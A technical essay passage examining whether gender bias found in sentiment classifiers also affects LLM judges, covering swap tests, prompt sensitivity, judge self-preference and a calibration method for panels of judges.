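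GPT-4o rated whether a reply reinforced a stereotype, not how warm or positive it was, so the result also isn't direct evidence about tone. Agreement about chatbots doesn't imply agreement about individual replies either. When people rated individual replies for stereotypes, bias and sentiment, they agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.01 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they agreed so little, one person's rating is a poor standard for evaluating any judge.

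## Where the comparison between classifiers and LLM judges holds and fails

Most of the evidence on gender bias in tone scoring concerns sentiment classifiers, and it is tempting to apply it directly to LLM judges. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Classifiers and judges both learn from text that people wrote, in which women and men appear in different contexts.
2. Both compute a score from every word of the input, so a word that is irrelevant to the question, such as "she", can change it.
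3. A judge therefore has the same gender bias as a classifier.

Step 1 is true but leaves out later training. Developers train a classifier further on labelled reviews or tweets, and a general language model on people's ratings of its answers. Either kind of training can change what the model associates with "she" and "he".

Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. Some valence systems in the 2018 competition favoured sentences about women and others favoured sentences about men, so one classifier's gender bias doesn't predict another's, let alone a judge's. Steps 1 and 2 support only the weaker conclusion that a judge may react to gendered words, in an unknown direction and by an unknown amount.

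### Irrelevant cues inside a judge

The best evidence for step 2 comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They took AI answers to 4,500 questions and changed things that shouldn't affect the score. For example, they rewrote the answer in a different tone, or added a note about the author or earlier reviewers' opinions. Seven LLM judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B). Graduate students who compared samples of the altered and original answers rated them as about equal.

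Xu and colleagues also examined the internal numbers of three of the models. They recorded these numbers with and without a cue and, from pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points, estimated a typical difference, v. They then changed the numbers directly while the model was scoring an answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the set of internal numbers at one stage of the calculation, and α sets the strength of the change. For the three unfavourable cues tested, adding v to an answer without the cue lowered its score, as the cue itself would have. Subtracting v from an answer with the cue nearly restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The reaction to a cue is thus a stable part of the judge's calculation and not just noise, which supports step 2.

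The study didn't test gender. Its "diversity" cue is a note that the author is an "LGBTQ+ advocate" or a "known extremist". The results also give reason not to infer the effect of gender from the effects of other cues. When the researchers replaced one cue's v with another's, the effect on scores fell by half or more. The effect also varied with the subject of the questions. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the note about an extremist lowered an answer's score by about 0.7 points on seven of the question sets, but by about 1.9 on the two about social situations and stereotypes. A judge whose scores for answers to mathematics questions aren't affected by "she" may therefore still score a message of condolence differently because of it.

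### What carries over

The swap test works for judges because it only compares two scores and requires no knowledge of how the program computed them.

Learned gender associations may affect LLM judges as well as classifiers. Mahmud and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models followed gender stereotypes in their judgements about occupations and made different decisions for male, female and neutral names.

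The comparison is best supported for detection error. In the TalkLife study, classifiers and large language models labelled the same posts, and both missed more emotion in men's posts than in women's. This is direct evidence of the same error in both, so it doesn't depend on the analogy between them.

LLM judges may be more accurate overall, but the more accurate scorer of single texts isn't always the safer choice for comparing women and men, because that comparison uses averages. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared LLM judges' sentiment ratings with human ones. The word-list programs VADER and TextBlob made larger errors on individual sentences, but their errors cancelled out better. Their average deviations from the human ratings were 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the judges.

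### Scores that depend on the instructions

A published classifier's score depends only on the text, whereas an LLM judge's score also depends on its prompt. The offset a and the detected share k in the equation for the score gap therefore apply only to a judge with a particular prompt. A swap test with one prompt doesn't show what would happen with another.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert one of eleven kinds of bias, including gender bias, into good answers to 50 questions. Six LLM judges mostly gave the altered answers lower scores. The altered answers contain material that the originals lack, so this is not a swap test. The added material itself may have lowered the scores, and the results don't show whether the judges score "she" and "he" differently.

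Gao and colleagues also compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one and conclude that the penalty for biased answers stays stable. Some of their own averages don't fit this conclusion. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 unaltered answers and another on 50 biased ones, then had GPT-4o score both copies' answers to new questions. The table shows how much higher the first copy scored:

| Questions | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt |
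|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Open-ended tasks (JudgeLM) | 0.40 | 1.17 |

The texts in each row were the same for both prompts, yet the gap between the two groups nearly halved in one case and almost tripled in another. A gap between messages to women and messages to men could change in the same way if a new prompt puts more weight on a quality in which the messages differ.

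Even the layout of the criteria affects scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept the texts and criteria the same and changed only how the prompt presented them. On one set of 2,780 responses, listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of the much smaller Qwen3 8B's. Adding an example of an answer with full marks changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores. Some of these changes may be noise, like the differences in results for identical CVs in the hiring study.

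Li and colleagues didn't test gender. If a researcher uses one prompt throughout, a shift that affects all texts equally leaves the score gap unchanged. But a prompt can hide a difference by pushing scores to one end of the scale. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses the top score, and when two messages both get a 5, their scores can't show whether one is warmer. A stricter prompt can help by leaving more room at the top of the scale. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5 out of 10.

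Instructions may matter less for sentiment than for other qualities. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that the amount of detail in the prompt barely affected sentiment ratings but did affect toxicity ratings. The definition of the scale can still make a large difference. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a prompt for rating sentiment from 0 to 5 that describes 0 both as negative and as "not positive". A neutral message might get 2.5 under the first description and 0 under the second.

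Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's messages to women and 40% of its messages to men are neutral, and the rest are friendly. If friendly messages score 4 and neutral messages score 2.5, the averages are 3.7 for women and 3.4 for men, a gap of 0.3. If neutral messages score 0 instead, the averages are 3.2 and 2.4, a gap of 0.8. The messages are read correctly in both cases, and the gap differs only because the two scales give neutral messages different scores.

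### The text around the reply

Researchers often run a classifier on each sentence of a reply and average the results, so "sister" affects only the score of the sentence it appears in. An LLM judge usually gives one score for the whole reply, so the dilution that probably explains the small differences in long film reviews may be weaker with a judge. A swap test on short and long messages would show whether it is.

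An LLM judge may also receive the user's request. If a user writes "I'm a mother of two and I've just been promoted" and the chatbot answers "You've earned this", the reply contains no gendered word that could shift the score of a classifier that receives only the reply. The word "mother" could still shift the score of a judge that receives the whole exchange. The sentiment prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* avoids this by including only the reply.

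However, a judge can more easily recognise "Well earned. Drinks on Friday?" as friendly if it also has the friend's excited message. Including the request may thus reduce detection error while making an offset possible. A researcher can keep most of the benefit by making both the request and the reply gender-neutral. This too needs checking with a judge, because Mahmud and colleagues cite a study in which language models handled gender-neutral pronouns worse than "he" and "she".

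Information outside the exchange can also affect an LLM judge's score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that LLM judges gave identical documents different marks when only the filename changed. In its test for bias against Asian authors, one average was zero because large effects on individual documents cancelled out. The effect of a filename also depended on whether the judge opened the document with a tool or received the text in its prompt. The study used only four documents and left gender to future research, but researchers can easily avoid the risk by leaving gendered names such as "Emily" out of filenames.

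### Instructions and training to ignore gender

Users can instruct an LLM judge to ignore gender, which they can't do with a word-list program. Gao and colleagues suggest the wording "Disregard any gender or identity information and evaluate only on answer quality". A similar instruction made little difference in the hiring study. Even if such an instruction worked perfectly, it would remove only the offset. A judge that fails to recognise friendliness in a terse message would still fail to recognise it when ignoring the recipient's gender.

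Developers also train language models not to express prejudice. That training could reduce a judge's gender error, reverse it, or remove it only in the situations the training covered. The higher scores for women's CVs are consistent with a reversal, though their cause is unknown. Mahmud and colleagues also cite a study in which the effect of names on hiring decisions depended partly on the wording of the prompt.

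Such training is less likely to remove small errors in tone scores. People who rate a model's answers can notice an insulting remark about women, but they can't notice that a warmth score of 3.6 would have been 3.5 with a man's name. Detection error is even harder to notice because it shows up only when people compare many texts. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS all made this error on the TalkLife posts, although their developers had trained them to avoid harmful answers.

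### Tone as a source of error in quality scores

A sentiment classifier is supposed to react to tone, but the same reaction can be an error in an LLM judge that rates quality. Suppose an AI model gives women and men equally good advice but writes more warmly to women. A judge that rewards warmth will score the advice to women higher, and a researcher who treats the classifier's tone score and the judge's quality score as independent evidence will count the same difference twice.

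The evidence for this effect is mixed. In the study by Xu and colleagues, rewriting answers in a more scholarly tone raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 0.17, while a sarcastic, emotional tone lowered it by only 0.07. Adding a note that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the score far more, by 1.56 points. But scholarly and sarcastic tones differ from warm and cold ones, so a rewrite that adds only friendliness might have a different effect. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which breaks LLM judging down into attributes, gives politeness an importance of 0.819, slightly above logical validity at 0.756.

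The effect is clearer in speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) had judges compare recordings of the same speaker reading the same text with different emotions. Four of five judges rated the sad version below the neutral one, and three preferred the happy version. This suggests that an audit of a voice assistant's tone needs its own tests, but it isn't evidence about gender, because the speaker was the same in each comparison.

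The reverse could also happen, with a judge rating a more useful reply as warmer. A researcher can test for both effects with two pairs of replies. The first pair gives the same advice in a plain and a friendly tone, and the quality score should stay the same. In the second, one reply is more complete but the tone is the same, so the warmth score should not change.

### A preference for the judge's own style

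Xu and colleagues also cite studies in which LLM judges favoured text from the same model. A sentiment classifier doesn't write text, so it can't have this bias. If a judge raises the scores of all its own texts equally, the gap between the scores of messages to women and to men stays the same. But suppose a model writes to women in its usual style and to men in an imitation of casual speech, with "hey" and "bro". A judge built on the same model may score the messages to women higher because they are more typical of its own writing, which would add to the gap.

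Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk. Li and colleagues took the weaker precaution of using judges that had not written any of the responses, but GPT-4o still scored some responses by GPT-3.5, an older model from the same developer. Researchers should also remove the names of AI models from the texts. Xu and colleagues found that putting "GPT-2:" before an answer lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 0.38, while "GPT-4:" hardly changed it.

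### Calibrating a panel of judges with altered pairs

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces errors peculiar to one judge, but not a stereotype they all share. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that agreement between judges can't reveal a shared error on its own. In their model, the scores depend on the quality being measured and on one irrelevant feature, and even with unlimited data, the pattern of scores doesn't show which is which. The agreement between the two judges in the study by Pauli and colleagues has this limitation, so the study's additional test with neutral words matters.

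VoirDire adds the missing information by changing the irrelevant feature on purpose. All judges score a set of texts and an altered copy of each. If Δ is the list of the judges' score changes for one pair, the method calculates

G = average of ΔΔᵀ

This table of numbers shows how strongly each judge reacts and which judges react together. The method then corrects the list of scores x for every text:

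x̃ = x − αGx / λ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, which measures the strongest joint reaction, and α, from 0 to 1, sets how much of it to remove. Finally, the method weights each judge so that the combined score varies a lot between different texts but little between a text and its altered copy.

An invented example with gender shows how this works. Two judges rate warmth accurately, except that female words add 0.3 to judge A's score and 0.1 to judge B's. With α at 1, the final score is equivalent to 1.5 times B's original score minus 0.5 times A's:

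| Message | Judge A | Judge B | Plain average | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With female words | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| With male words | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on twelve datasets, and the largest reduction in error was on a sentiment task in which eleven small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. The average error was 1.09 stars with a plain average of the judges' scores, 0.69 with the best existing method and 0.51 with VoirDire. The altered copies had shorter wording or different formatting, and 32 pairs for each kind of change were enough. Part of the improvement probably comes from giving less weight to erratic judges, because G also includes random changes in their scores.

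None of the twelve tests involved gender. A researcher could use swapped texts as the altered pairs, but the method would have trouble with the most important error, a bias that the judges share. If female words add 0.2 to both judges' scores, every weighted average (with weights that add up to 1) is also 0.2 too high. With α at 1, the correction would remove the judges' shared response to warmth along with their response to gender, since both move the two scores equally. The method needs judges whose relative sensitivity to gender differs from their relative sensitivity to tone.

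Noise is another difficulty. In the hiring study, the average gender difference was 0.162, and random differences between identical CVs had a standard deviation of 0.57. G uses squared changes, so with similar numbers the noise would contribute about twelve times as much as gender to each judge's own entry (0.57² / 0.162² ≈ 12). Averaging several runs of each judge before calculating G would reduce the noise.

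The researcher would also have to change how the method chooses its settings. Shin and Sala keep a kind of altered pair only if it reduces the overall error on texts with human ratings. A gender offset of 0.02 barely changes that error, so the method might discard the gender pairs. An audit should include them anyway and check how much of the offset remains.

Swapped pairs would also fail to correct detection error. That would take pairs of messages that differ in style but are equally warm, such as an effusive message and a terse one that people rate the same. VoirDire could use such pairs, but finding them requires human ratings, which a researcher could use to correct the score gap directly. Measuring each judge's offset and subtracting it is a simpler way to correct an average gap between women and men. VoirDire may be more useful when a company needs fair scores for individual replies.

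### Which findings to assume and which to measure again

If sentiment classifiers make a certain error, it is reasonable to start by assuming that an LLM judge might make it too. The direction and size of the error need to be measured again on the judge itself.

| Finding about classifiers | Use for an LLM judge |
|---|---|
| Gendered words can change a score | Assume it until a swap test puts a tight enough bound on the effect |
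| A scorer can miss more sentiment in one gender's writing | Assume it for men's posts; measure it for AI text |
| High accuracy doesn't rule out a gender gap | Assume it |
| The average offset is often 1% to 3% of the scale or less | Measure it for each model and prompt |
| Many tools rate text about women as more positive | Measure the direction, which may change with the task |
| Differences are smaller in long texts | Measure it on texts of the intended length |
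| A reply without gendered words has no offset | Assume it only if nothing else in the prompt indicates gender |

The measurements apply only to the model version, instructions and scale that were tested. A researcher who changes any of these should repeat the swap test, and also the comparison with human ratings if the result depends on it.
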